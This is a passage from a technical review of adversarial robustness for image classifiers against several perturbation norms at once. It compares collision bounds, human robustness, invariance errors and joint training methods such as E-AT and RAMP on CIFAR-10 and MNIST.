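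Later work sometimes omits the caveat. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), which combines 21 attacks in training, calls the theory of mutually exclusive perturbations (Tramèr and Boneh's name for such pairs) "a fundamental limitation". It also takes a CIFAR-10 network already robust to l-infinity noise and measures how training against various attacks changes its robustness to each. The changes add up to −0.355, so on balance the attacks interfere with one another. But the paper also reports a negative gain from training against pixel attacks, and suggests that the network's starting weights may be the cause. Such measurements record how one network responds to one way of training, so they can't show whether a better network exists.

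### A test for collisions between perturbation types

For a fixed set of images, one can determine whether any classifier could resist a union of perturbation types. Two images $x$ and $x'$ with different labels collide, and so force an error, if $x+\delta=x'+\delta'$ for some allowed perturbations $\delta$ and $\delta'$. If no two images collide, a perfectly robust classifier exists. It assigns each image's label to every point an attacker can reach from that image, which works because no point needs two labels.

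Rearranging the equation gives $x'-x=\delta-\delta'$. The norm budgets treat increases and decreases alike, so two pictures collide exactly when their difference, $d=x'-x$, is the sum of two allowed perturbations. With l-infinity and l1 noise, this can happen in three ways. If both perturbations are l-infinity noise, the largest $|d_i|$ must be at most $2\epsilon_\infty$. If both are l1 noise, the sum of the $|d_i|$ must be at most $2\epsilon_1$. If there is one of each, the l-infinity perturbation can remove up to $\epsilon_\infty$ from every difference, and the l1 perturbation has to cover whatever remains:

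$$\sum_i \max\big(|d_i|-\epsilon_\infty,\;0\big)\;\le\;\epsilon_1$$

Only mixed collisions can create a trade-off between perturbation types. For example, a collision between two l-infinity perturbations lowers the best possible accuracy of the l-infinity specialist too.

If two CIFAR-10 pictures differ by 0.1 (about 25 of 255 brightness steps) in each of their 3,072 values, L-infinity noise at the usual budget of 8/255 removes 0.031 from each difference and leaves 0.069. The remaining differences add up to about 211, far more than the l1 budget of 12. To collide, the two pictures would have to be nearly the same photograph, for instance matching to within 8 brightness steps everywhere except at about four pixels.

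### Distances between classes in real datasets

Besides the CIFAR-10 minimum of 0.21, Yang and colleagues measured l-infinity distances between classes of at least 0.74 for MNIST, 0.18 for a subset of ImageNet and 0.09 for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They first had to remove a handful of duplicated or very noisy images from the ImageNet subset and SVHN. All these distances are more than twice the budgets that the paper lists as typical, so two l-infinity perturbations within those budgets cannot produce a collision. Mixed collisions are still possible, because a distance of 0.21 guarantees only that one value differs by that much, and an l1 budget of 12 could change more than fifty values by the same amount.

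If two identical images have different labels, no classifier can get both right, whatever the perturbation budget. *OCCAM* (2024), a paper on choosing classifiers that need less computation for easier images, searched for such duplicates and found none in CIFAR-10, 3 among 20,000 CIFAR-100 images and 8 among 40,000 ImageNet images. It also found that classes were separated in the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms, but it measured the distances between features computed by trained networks, so those distances cannot be compared with pixel perturbation budgets.

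In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) calculated the minimum number of errors that collisions force when there are two classes. Their method pairs colliding images, one from each class, and uses no image twice. Any classifier makes at least one error on each pair, and they proved that, with as many pairs as possible, the best classifier makes no other errors. They applied the method to 2,000 images of cats and 2,000 of horses from CIFAR-10. Under l-infinity noise, the lowest possible error stayed at zero up to a budget of about 0.2, more than six times the usual budget.

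Dai and colleagues extended the calculation to more classes. They give each picture $v$ a number $q_v$, the probability that a classifier labels it correctly under the worst attack. If pictures from different classes can all be turned into the same image, their $q_v$ cannot add up to more than 1, because the classifier's probabilities for that image add up to 1. With $p_v$ as the weight of each picture in the dataset, the best achievable accuracy is

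$$\max_{q\ge 0}\ \sum_v p_v\,q_v \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{v\in e} q_v\le 1 \ \text{ for every set } e \text{ of colliding pictures}$$

On the CIFAR-10 training set, the average l2 distance from an image to its nearest neighbour in another class ranged from 8.2 for deer to 10.9 for trucks. At an l2 budget of 4, eight times the usual one, birds and deer were the hardest pair to tell apart.

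Both methods work for any set of allowed changes, so they could handle a union of norms, but both papers report results for one norm at a time. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) reviews later extensions of this work to more classes and other measures of error, but it mentions no results for unions, and nobody appears to have published any.

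For the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, though, the l2 result comes close to giving the answer. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so no single difference can exceed 1. If one l-infinity and one l1 perturbation make two pictures collide, the squared l2 distance between the pictures is at most

$$3072\,\epsilon_\infty^2+(1+\epsilon_\infty)\,\epsilon_1\approx 3.0+12.4=15.4$$

and the distance itself is at most 3.92. Similar arithmetic for the other combinations gives these limits:

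| Perturbation of one picture | Perturbation of the other | Largest l2 distance at which they can collide |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 0.5 | 2.24 |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | l1, 12 | 3.92 |
| l2, 0.5 | l1, 12 | 3.96 |
| l1, 12 | l1, 12 | 4.90 |

Dai and colleagues report that the lowest possible error on CIFAR-10 is zero for an l2 budget of 2.0. Two pictures collide at that budget if they are within 4.0 of each other, so an error of zero means that no two pictures with different labels are that close. Every mixed collision in the table requires a distance below 4.0, so the CIFAR-10 training set should contain none among the three norms.

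The zero may be rounded. Dai and colleagues also report zero for MNIST at a budget of 2.0, although their own calculation for three of the ten digits gives 0.45%. Even if it is rounded, mixed collisions probably could not force errors on more than about 1% of CIFAR-10 training images, and more than a third would need collisions to force a gap.

The same shortcut does not work for MNIST, where Tramèr and Boneh used much larger budgets. With 0.3 for l-infinity and 10 for l1, the formula allows collisions at l2 distances of up to 9.1, and the average distance to the nearest digit of another class is only 4.3 to 7.1. The limit of 9.1 is an overestimate because it assumes that every pixel differs, whereas most MNIST pixels are black in both pictures. But some mixed collisions are plausible, so part of the large gap on MNIST could come from the data. Checking every pair of digits with the exact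 formula would show how much.

### Why a separated sample does not settle the question

The artificial distribution passes the collision test. Again with $\alpha=2$ and 3,072 weak features, two examples with opposite labels typically differ by about 1.1 in each weak feature, because the random noise is much larger than the label's slight effect. After an l-infinity perturbation of 0.072, the remaining differences add up to about 3,250, far more than the l1 budget of 2. A sample of any realistic size would therefore contain no collisions. A classifier that memorised the sample could be perfectly robust on it, but no classifier can have an average error below 1/2 on new examples.

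This happens because random points in thousands of dimensions are nearly always far apart, even when the distributions they come from overlap. A sample that contains collisions can be used to show that some errors are unavoidable, but a sample without them doesn't show that errors on new pictures are avoidable. Yang and colleagues argue that these artificial distributions are unlike photographs because their classes overlap, since bell curves extend forever. But that compares the full artificial distribution with a finite sample of photographs. They acknowledge that their measurements do not guarantee robustness on the full distribution. They add that test pictures are also far from training pictures of other classes, at least 0.22 apart for CIFAR-10, but new examples from the artificial distribution would be far from old ones too.

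Some evidence suggests that classes overlap more in the population of photographs than in the samples. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) notes that when people relabelled CIFAR-10 pictures, they disagreed about more than a third of them. The paper argues that every classifier must make some errors, because a blurred 32-by-32 picture may not contain enough information to determine its class. The figure overstates the problem, since it counts a picture as disputed even if only one person dissented. Ordinary networks classify about 96% or more of unaltered pictures correctly, so most of the disputed pictures must have a usable label. Ambiguity in unaltered pictures also lowers the best possible accuracy of both specialists and joint models.

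Even if a robust classifier exists for the whole population, training may not find it. The classifier in the collision test looks up stored pictures and has no useful rule for pictures far from all of them. Tramèr and Boneh's joint networks were similarly limited, since they were perfect only on their training pictures. At larger budgets, networks fail on the training pictures too. Dai and colleagues trained a network to tell planes, birds and ships apart. Its error under l2 attack was about 60%, compared with 67% for guessing, at a budget where the lowest possible error was close to zero.

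Yang and colleagues tested training methods for l-infinity noise and found signs that the methods generalised poorly. For one method, adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised accuracy under attack on new CIFAR-10 pictures from 48.6% to 52.3%. It also cut the gap between training and test accuracy under attack from 42.7 to 26.5 points. Both runs used the same pictures, so the data did not limit accuracy to the lower score.

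### Human vision as an existence proof

A classifier that does well on new pictures is better evidence about the population than distances in a sample. People are the obvious candidate, since they recognise a cat through film grain and rarely mistake it for a dog because of four stray white pixels. If human vision can resist every perturbation type at once, then a classifier can do so on pictures it has never seen.

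People could show that the data do not force today's gap without being perfectly robust. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* estimates that people are 90% accurate under l-infinity noise. At that accuracy, they would need only 77% against l1 noise to beat Tramèr and Boneh's weaker specialist on the union of the two, even in the worst case, where no picture fools them under both. They would need 84% against l1 noise to match a stronger specialist, the scaling study's best l-infinity model, which reached 74%. Both figures seem achievable, but nobody appears to have measured human accuracy on a union of perturbation types.

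A more serious weakness of the argument is that the perturbations in the human study were designed to fool a network, not people. An attacker cannot compute gradients through a person's visual system, so nobody knows how well people would do against perturbations optimised for them. The 90% is therefore an optimistic estimate of human robustness. The scaling study also cites experiments in which small l2 perturbations of high-resolution photographs misled people, especially when the perturbations came from attacks on robust networks. Giving people more time to look did not always help.

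People's robustness is evidence that a suitable classifier exists. It does not show whether a network could learn one from CIFAR-10, because people learn to see from far more than its 50,000 small training photographs.

### Invariance errors

Robustness stops being desirable when a perturbation changes the label people would give an image. If it turns a 3 into a 5, for example, a classifier should change its answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied cases where the classifier does not. They call a perturbed image an invariance adversarial example if the perturbation stays within the budget and changes the label people give but not the classifier's answer.

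To make such examples from MNIST digits, they found the closest training picture of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and made the original look as much like it as the budget allowed. They also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the labels were for the same new digit.

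| l-infinity budget | Success rate, automatic changes | Success rate, changes made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST tests used an l-infinity budget of 0.3. At that budget, the original label is wrong for a fair share of the pictures an attacker can produce, because people now see a different digit. Robust networks did worse on these pictures than undefended networks did. When people saw a new digit, an undefended network chose the same digit 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained against l-infinity noise never did.

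A formal guarantee of robustness does not prevent the problem. One MNIST classifier came with a proof that at least 87% of its answers on test digits would stay correct under any l-infinity perturbation of up to 0.4. On 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people 63% of the time. On digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it assumes that the right answer never changes within that limit.

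Tramèr and colleagues explain how such a classifier can score well on ordinary test digits. A tidy dataset contains clues that predict the label and are very hard to disturb but have little to do with what the picture shows. In MNIST, the number of pixels above half brightness is a fairly good sign of an 8, and l-infinity noise of 0.4 does not destroy it. A classifier can use such clues because the dataset contains none of the in-between pictures on which the clues fail.

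This makes it harder to use human accuracy as a ceiling. Benchmarks keep the original label after an attack, so a classifier can score higher by ignoring changes that people rightly notice. A network could in principle exceed the human 90% on CIFAR-10 this way. Union accuracy above that level would therefore be weak evidence of better vision, and a lower score could partly reflect labels that no longer fit the altered images.

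For photographs at the usual budgets, the effect is smaller. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which l-infinity noise of 16/255 made an ImageNet cat look like a shower curtain, and other work in which noise of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues found that no two CIFAR-10 training pictures of different classes can be perturbed into the same image until the l-infinity budget reaches about 27/255. Attackers therefore need less noise to produce a convincing picture of another class than to reach one in the dataset, so distances within the dataset overstate how far apart the classes are. The scaling study estimates that at 8/255, about one in ten attacked pictures no longer fits its label. That is too few to make the gap in Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 experiment unavoidable, since they used half that l-infinity budget, unless l1 noise makes many more pictures stop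 fitting their labels.

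## How much of the gap depends on the joint training method?

The CIFAR-10 images do not seem to make the gap unavoidable at the usual budgets, so the joint training method is an obvious possible cause. The cleanest test changes only the method and keeps the network and images the same. Most such comparisons use a ResNet-18 and the standard budgets of 8/255 for l-infinity, 0.5 for l2 and 12 for l1. The results below do too, unless noted otherwise.

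Avg, max and MSD, the methods from 2019, all use every norm for every picture. An epoch (one pass through the training pictures) therefore takes two to three times as long as it does for a specialist. The next methods began as attempts to reduce this training time.

### One attack per batch

Madaan, Shin and Hwang proposed stochastic adversarial training (SAT) in 2021. It handles the training pictures in small batches:

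1. Pick l-infinity, l2 or l1 at random.
2. Attack every picture in the batch under that norm only.
3. Update the weights on the altered pictures, then move to the next batch.

Croce and Hein timed a SAT epoch at 161 seconds, compared with 151 for an l-infinity specialist and 479 for avg. But SAT trains the network on a random type of perturbation, which is often not the most harmful one.

Croce and Hein's own method, extreme-norm adversarial training (E-AT), trains against l-infinity and l1 attacks but not l2. Their reason is geometric. A linear classifier that resists both l-infinity noise up to 8/255 and l1 noise up to 12 also resists every weighted average of the two, and those averages include all l2 noise up to about 0.62. Neural networks aren't linear, but max training gave some support for leaving out l2. When Croce and Hein recorded which attack raised the loss most, it was usually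 l-infinity. It was l1 three to four times less often, and almost never l2.

E-AT also adjusts how often it uses each attack:

1. Keep a running average of the network's error under each attack, using only the batches on which that attack ran, and reset both averages every epoch.
2. Pick attack $p$ for the next batch with probability

$$\Pr(p)=\frac{\text{err}_p}{\text{err}_1+\text{err}_\infty},\qquad p\in\{1,\infty\}$$

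3. Run that attack on the batch and update the weights.

For example, the l-infinity specialist has an error of 51.9% under l-infinity noise and 92.3% under l1 noise, so E-AT would pick l1 for 64% of batches. That share moves back towards half as the l1 error falls. The weighting made no difference to union accuracy when Croce and Hein trained a ResNet-18 from scratch (42.4% either way), and it added less than a percentage point when they fine-tuned one that was already robust to l1 or l2 noise.

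### Logit pairing and gradient projection

Training on a new perturbation type tends to erase robustness to an old one. When Croce and Hein trained a model specialized for l1 robustness against l-infinity noise alone for three epochs, its l-infinity accuracy rose from 22.0% to 44.2%, but its l1 accuracy fell from 60.3% to 25.4%. In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) tried to prevent this kind of loss with a two-part method.

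The first is logit pairing, which pushes the network to give similar predictions for two altered versions of the same picture. Jiang and Singh apply it to the two perturbation types whose allowed sets have the largest volume, on the grounds that these conflict most. At the standard budgets, that means l-infinity and l1. For each batch, the method works as follows:

1. Run an l-infinity attack and an l1 attack on every picture.
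2. Find the $n_c$ pictures that the network still labels correctly under the l-infinity attack. Call this set $\gamma$.
3. For each picture in $\gamma$, compare the class probabilities the network gives under the two attacks, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they move apart.
4. For every picture in the batch, take the higher of its two classification losses, as in max training, and average these to get $L_{\max}$.
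5. Update the weights to reduce the sum

$$L=L_{\max}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i\in\gamma}\sum_{j}p^{\infty}_{ij}\,\log\frac{p^{\infty}_{ij}}{p^{1}_{ij}}$$

Here $p^{\infty}_{ij}$ and $p^{1}_{ij}$ are the probabilities of class $j$ for picture $i$ under each attack, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the pairing term. The restriction to $\gamma$ matters because it avoids copying wrong predictions from one attack to the other. The exact measure of difference matters less, since replacing KL with squared error or cosine similarity changed union accuracy after fine-tuning by at most 0.4 points.

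Gradient projection, the second part, borrows from ordinary training on unaltered pictures. Jiang and Singh use it when they train from scratch. In each epoch:

1. Start from the current weights $\theta$, train for one epoch on unaltered pictures, and record the change in the weights, $g_n$.
2. Return to $\theta$, train for one epoch on attacked pictures, and record that change, $g_a$.
3. In each layer, measure the cosine of the angle between the two changes. If it is positive, multiply $g_n$ by it; if not, discard $g_n$ for that layer. Call the result $g_p$.
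4. Set the new weights to $\theta+\beta g_p+(1-\beta)g_a$, with $\beta=0.5$.

Only the logit pairing is specific to joint training. Gradient projection works just as well with a single attack, so it can improve a specialist model too.

### Six methods on the same network

Croce and Hein trained ResNet-18s from scratch for 80 epochs with five joint methods, using ten-step attacks, and averaged three runs of each method. Jiang and Singh later added RAMP and averaged five runs. The gap in the table is 48.1%, the lowest of the specialists' accuracies, minus each method's union accuracy.

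| Method | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union | Gap | l-infinity plus l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, each on its own type | 48.1% | 68.7% | 59.5% | | | 107.6 |
| Avg | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% | 8.0 points | 92.9 |
| SAT | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% | 7.7 points | 94.7 |
| E-AT | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 5.7 points | 96.0 |
| MSD | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% | 4.2 points | 94.4 |
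| Max | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% | 4.1 points | 94.3 |
| RAMP | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6% | 3.5 points | 94.3 |

The choice of method therefore accounts for more than half of the gap that avg leaves. But the last column suggests that most of this improvement comes from trading l1 accuracy for l-infinity accuracy. From SAT to RAMP, l-infinity accuracy rises by 5.3 points and l1 accuracy falls by 5.7. L-infinity is the hardest type, so a method that favours it will raise union accuracy even if the two types remain just as hard to combine. Average accuracy ranks the methods differently, with SAT and E-AT highest at 54.2% and RAMP at 53.4%.

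All six methods score between 92.9 and 96.0 on the combined score, and even the best, E-AT, is 11.6 points short of the two specialists. This looks like a real trade-off for a ResNet-18 trained on 50,000 images with methods like these. The results don't establish whether the limit comes from the network, the number of images or something the methods share.

RAMP's lead over max is also small. The difference is 0.6 points, with a standard error of about 0.5, since the standard deviation across runs was 0.6 points for RAMP and 0.7 for max. RAMP needed a pairing weight of 5 to reach 44.6%. With a weight of 2, which Jiang and Singh chose for their main experiments because it kept more accuracy on unaltered pictures, RAMP scored 44.0%, the same as max, which dates from 2019.

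Differences between implementations can be larger than this. Stronger attacks cut the union accuracy of Maini and colleagues' MSD network from 47.0% to 41.4%. Croce and Hein trained their own version of MSD, which scored 43.9% under the same attacks, 2.5 points higher than the original network.

The same problem makes the ranking on a wider network, WideResNet-28-10, hard to trust. Croce and Hein reported 46.4% union accuracy for E-AT. Jiang and Singh could not get the code for that experiment, so they wrote their own version and got 44.0%. Their RAMP network scored 45.8%, which is higher than their E-AT result but lower than the original. The best published union accuracy in this set is 47.4%, from Croce and Hein's max network.

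### Three epochs of robust fine-tuning

A joint model need not start from random weights. Croce and Hein took an l-infinity specialist that had almost no resistance to l1 noise and trained it with E-AT for three more epochs, about eight minutes on a single graphics processor. They repeated this five times, with these average results:

| ResNet-18 | Unaltered | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
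| l-infinity specialist | 83.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| After three epochs of E-AT | 82.7% | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 42.2% |

Accuracy against l1 perturbations rose by 41 points, while l-infinity accuracy fell by 3.8 points and accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by one point. When a model trained against one perturbation type fails against another, that is therefore poor evidence that a model can't be robust to both, since a few minutes of training can fix most of the failure.

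The method mattered less here than in training from scratch. Avg reached 40.6%, SAT 41.0%, max 42.2% and MSD 42.6%, and Jiang and Singh got 43.1% with RAMP. These networks ended up close to the ones trained from scratch, despite a very different starting point. Both approaches may reach the same limit, or three epochs of training at a falling learning rate may just happen to stop at a similar point.

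The results of longer fine-tuning favour the second reading. In a single series of E-AT runs, extending fine-tuning from three epochs to fifteen raised l-infinity accuracy from 43.4% to 44.9% and l1 accuracy from 48.0% to 52.1%, so the model did not simply trade one for the other. The combined score of 97.0 is higher than that of any method in the from-scratch table. Union accuracy rose from 41.2% to 43.2%. RAMP reached 44.9% after fifteen epochs, the highest union accuracy that either paper reports for a ResNet-18, but still 3.2 points below the original specialist.

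### E-AT and RAMP from the same starting weights

The strongest evidence that the method matters comes from a WideResNet-28-10 that Carmon and colleagues trained in 2019 against l-infinity perturbations, using 500,000 extra images. Jiang and Singh fine-tuned it once with E-AT and once with RAMP, so both runs had the same architecture, starting weights and pool of training images. Croce and Hein measured the original network's figures on 1,000 test images, while the other two rows use all 10,000.

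| Network | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original l-infinity specialist | 59.1% | 65.7% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Fine-tuned with E-AT | 51.8% | 74.6% | 53.3% | 47.9% |
| Fine-tuned with RAMP | 55.9% | 74.7% | 55.7% | 52.7% |

RAMP's union accuracy is 4.8 points higher than E-AT's, and this time it did not gain l-infinity robustness by giving up l1 robustness. The gap to the original specialist falls from 11.2 points to 6.4. If the result is right, over two fifths of what looked like a conflict between perturbation types was due to a weakness of E-AT.

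This result calls for caution. It is an outlier, since RAMP's advantage was between 1.7 and 2.4 points on the other four CIFAR-10 networks that Jiang and Singh fine-tuned. One of those four is also a WideResNet-28-10. Its l-infinity accuracy started almost four points higher, yet RAMP's reported l-infinity and l2 accuracies for the two networks are the same to the decimal. That may be a coincidence, but an independent repeat would be useful. Croce and Hein's own E-AT run on the Carmon network also did slightly better, at 48.7% on their smaller test set.

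RAMP also had more computing time. It attacks each picture twice, while E-AT attacks it once, and in Jiang and Singh's timings an epoch on this network took 1,110 seconds with RAMP and 546 with E-AT. The ResNet-18 results allow a rough correction. Three epochs of RAMP gave 43.1%, compared with 43.1% for five epochs of E-AT and 42.6% for seven. Seven epochs of RAMP gave 43.8%, compared with 43.2% for fifteen of E-AT. With equal computing time, RAMP's lead on ResNet-18 is therefore roughly 0 to 0.6 percentage points. Nobody has published the same correction for the Carmon network.

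The methods differ more when the budgets change. With an l2 budget of 1.5 instead of 0.5, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch with E-AT had a union accuracy of 25.5%, against 35.6% for max and 37.1% for RAMP. E-AT does worse because l2 is now the hardest type and E-AT never trains on it. Jiang and Singh's volume rule avoids this problem by selecting l2 and l-infinity as the training pair at these budgets.

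### A different optimiser

All the methods so far change which altered pictures the network trains on. Researchers can also change the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into new weights. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared four optimisers in joint training against l-infinity and l1 noise at the standard budgets. They trained for 100 epochs. For each batch, they picked one of the two norms, attacked the pictures with ten steps, and updated the weights.

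The usual choice is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights against a running average of recent gradients. AdamW rescales the step separately for each weight. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) first nudges the weights in the direction that raises the loss, then computes the gradient there, which favours solutions that survive small changes to the weights. Muon treats each layer's weights as a matrix $W$ and the running average of its gradients as another matrix, $M$. At each step:

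1. Update $M$ with the new gradient.
2. Replace $M$ with $U$, the closest matrix whose singular values are all 1. In effect, $U$ keeps the directions in $M$ and gives them all the same strength.
3. Set $W$ to $(1-\eta\lambda)W-\eta U$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ here is the weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

Yan and colleagues proved that this keeps the largest singular value of each weight matrix below roughly $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the weight decay, unless the value starts higher. A low bound would limit how much the network could amplify a small change to an image. But their weight decay of 0.0005 gives a bound of about 2,000 per layer, which is far too high to guarantee useful robustness. They describe the bound as a structural property of training, not a tight certificate.

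Because they also trained specialists with each optimiser, their tables show how the same change affects both sides of the gap:

| Network and optimiser | l-infinity specialist | Joint model, union | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 45.8% | 40.4% | 5.4 points |
| ResNet-18, AdamW | 39.6% | 36.5% | 3.1 points |
| ResNet-18, Muon | 43.9% | 39.3% | 4.6 points |
| WideResNet-34-10, SGD | 44.1% | 37.7% | 6.4 points |
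| WideResNet-34-10, AdamW | 42.5% | 37.2% | 5.3 points |
| WideResNet-34-10, Muon | 46.7% | 37.9% | 8.8 points |
| WideResNet-34-10, SAM | 46.1% | 40.6% | 5.4 points |

Muon performs worse than SGD on the ResNet-18. On the wider network, it raises the specialist's accuracy by 2.6 points but the joint model's by only 0.2, so the gap widens. SAM raises the specialist's accuracy by 2.0 points and the joint model's by 2.9, but computes two gradients per step. AdamW has the narrowest gap on both networks but also the worst accuracies, so a narrow gap can come from a weak specialist.

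Yan and colleagues reported the version of each network that did best against l-infinity noise during training, whatever perturbation type the network was trained to resist, which complicates the comparison. For SGD on the wider network, the l1 specialist selected this way had an l1 accuracy of only 33.3%, although the same network reached 51.0% by the end of training. The table therefore uses only the l-infinity specialist as its standard.

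The choice of when to stop training also matters more than the choice of optimiser. On the wider network, the joint SGD model's union accuracy fell from 37.7% at its best to 31.4% in the last epoch. Muon's fell from 37.9% to 37.1%, and SAM's barely changed. Muon's lead over SGD is therefore 5.7 points with the final weights but only 0.2 points with the best weights.

### Penalising correlated weights

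*S2O* adds a term to the training loss that discourages correlations between a network's weights. It is based on a bound on the difference between robust error on training images and on new ones, which tightens as the correlations weaken. Computing the correlations directly would take far too much memory, so the method estimates them from neuron outputs on both unaltered and attacked images, and only for the last layer. Training takes about a fifth longer with the added term.

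Added to RAMP on a ResNet-18, the penalty gave small gains at two sets of budgets, neither of them the standard one:

| Budgets (l-infinity, l2, l1) | RAMP, union | RAMP with the penalty, union |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | 59.1% | 59.9% |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | 37.1% | 37.5% |

The first row is a much easier problem than it appears. If every one of the 3,072 values in a picture changes by 2/255, the l2 size of the change is

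$$\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{2}{255}\approx 0.43$$

which is inside the l2 budget of 0.5. Every l-infinity perturbation is then also an allowed l2 perturbation, and only two distinct types remain. Those two get along well. Croce and Hein's l1 specialist scored 59.5% against l1 noise and 64.9% against l2 noise without ever training on l2, so its union accuracy at these budgets is probably close to 59.5% too. RAMP with the penalty does about as well as that specialist, and the gap has practically disappeared. This happened on a small network with no extra pictures, which shows how strongly the size of the gap depends on the budgets.

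In the second row, no set of perturbations contains another. But calculating the gap for that row would require an l2 specialist trained at a budget of 1.5, and *S2O* compares RAMP only with other joint models at that setting.

### Averaging the weights of specialists

*Generalist++* takes the opposite approach to joint training. Instead of exposing one network to every attack, it trains several networks of the same design side by side and merges their weights as they go. With two perturbation types, the procedure is:

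1. Train one network on l-infinity attacks and another on l2 attacks, each with its own loss and learning rate if desired.
2. After every step, move a third, global network slightly towards a weighted average of the two:

$$\theta_g\leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_g+0.001\,\big(\gamma\,\theta_\infty+(1-\gamma)\,\theta_2\big)$$

3. After an initial period, copy the global weights back into both networks at regular intervals, so that they don't drift too far apart for averaging to make sense.
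4. Keep only the global network at the end.

Another version adds a third network that trains on unaltered images. The finished classifier is no larger than an ordinary one, so any improvement could be attributed to the training method. But the design has no l1 network, and the other methods lose most in the trade-off between l1 and l-infinity. Robustness to l-infinity and l2 perturbations alone can't be compared with the three-norm union accuracies of RAMP or E-AT.

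None of this newer work improves on RAMP at the standard budgets. The highest union accuracy for a ResNet-18 is still Jiang and Singh's 44.9%. They also got the highest among all these methods, 53.3%, by fine-tuning WideResNet-70-16, a far larger network that had also been trained on extra images.

### Do the small recent gains point to a floor?

Max training gives a ResNet-18 a union accuracy of 44.0%, and methods developed in the five years since have added less than a percentage point. This may suggest, but does not prove, that the remaining gap of three or four points is permanent.

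Progress would slow somewhat even if the gap had no floor. Union accuracy cannot exceed a model's l-infinity accuracy, and the best joint models are already within about two points of the l-infinity specialist on that type. Unless joint training makes a network better at l-infinity than the specialist, there is little left to gain. The methods in the series also share the same network, 50,000 pictures, ten-step attacks and, when they start from scratch, 80-epoch schedule, and any of these could cause a plateau.

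Robustness to single perturbation types reached a similar plateau, which came from the training method rather than the network. Plain adversarial training gives a ResNet-18 about 47% or 48% accuracy against l-infinity noise. Two later changes to the method raised that figure without more training images or a larger network. TRADES adds a separate penalty when an attack changes the network's prediction, and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) trains the network to withstand small harmful changes to its weights, much as SAM does. *S2O* reports 51.7% for the two combined, and 52.4% when the correlation penalty is added.

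The specialists in the ResNet-18 comparisons, however, all use plain adversarial training. RAMP's best ResNet-18 trails the 52.4% specialist by 7.5 points, rather than 3.2. Researchers have worked hard to improve the joint models but left the specialists as they were, which narrows the measured gap for reasons unrelated to any trade-off.

Some of the improvements credited to joint training also help specialists. Jiang and Singh found that gradient projection alone raised their l-infinity specialist's accuracy from 47.4% to 48.3%, a larger gain than RAMP's advantage over max. When both the jointly trained model and the specialist use gradient projection, the gap for training from scratch is 3.7 points, barely less than the 4.1-point gap between max and a specialist trained without gradient projection.

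A fair comparison would train the joint model with the same methods as the specialist. Croce and Hein came close on WideResNet-28-10 by using the TRADES loss for both. The l-infinity specialist scored 52.0% and the best joint model 47.4%, a gap of 4.6 points. Both scores were higher than on the ResNet-18 and the gap was about the same, but the network also changed, so the improvement may not come from the loss alone. AWP might help joint models more than specialists, since SAM, a similar method, helped Yan and colleagues' joint model more than their specialist. No one has yet trained a joint ResNet-18 with TRADES and AWP, so the 7.5-point gap is between a carefully tuned specialist and a joint model without the same tuning.

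## Do larger models narrow the gap?

The ResNet-18s in the comparisons so far have about 11 million parameters, which is small by current standards. A network of that size may have enough capacity to learn the features that resist one perturbation type, but not those that resist three. If limited capacity explains the gap, larger networks should narrow it, even with the same images and training method.

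### Tasks that only a larger network can solve

According to the capacity hypothesis, robust classifiers exist, but the networks in use are too simple to represent them. Nakkiran proved that this can happen with l-infinity noise, using artificial tasks, in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019). In one task, each of many inputs equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability 51% and its opposite otherwise. With 100,000 inputs, the sign of their sum is almost always right, because the sum averages 2,000 in the label's favour and typically varies by about 316. But l-infinity noise of 0.5 can move the sum by 50,000. Nakkiran proved that every classifier based on a weighted sum fails on a fixed share of attacked examples, however many inputs there are. A slightly more complex classifier removes the noise by rounding each input to +1 or −1 before adding.

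In a harder task, one input reveals the label faintly, and the others encode it in a way that takes a very long computation to decode. An ordinary classifier can read the label from the first input. A robust classifier has to do the computation because noise can erase that input, so it can be exponentially more complex than an ordinary one.

The same idea can produce a gap between joint and specialist models. In Tramèr and Boneh's artificial distribution, an attacker who can choose between l1 and l-infinity noise can make the two classes look identical. Suppose the strong feature always equals the label, and we add a code like the one above, with every bit repeated so often that noise can't change it. Small networks still make almost perfect specialists, because one can read the strong feature and another can add up the weak ones. But when the attacker can choose either noise type, only the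 code still identifies the class. A small joint network therefore does little better than guessing, while one large enough to decode gets everything right, which reduces the robustness gap from about 50 points to zero.

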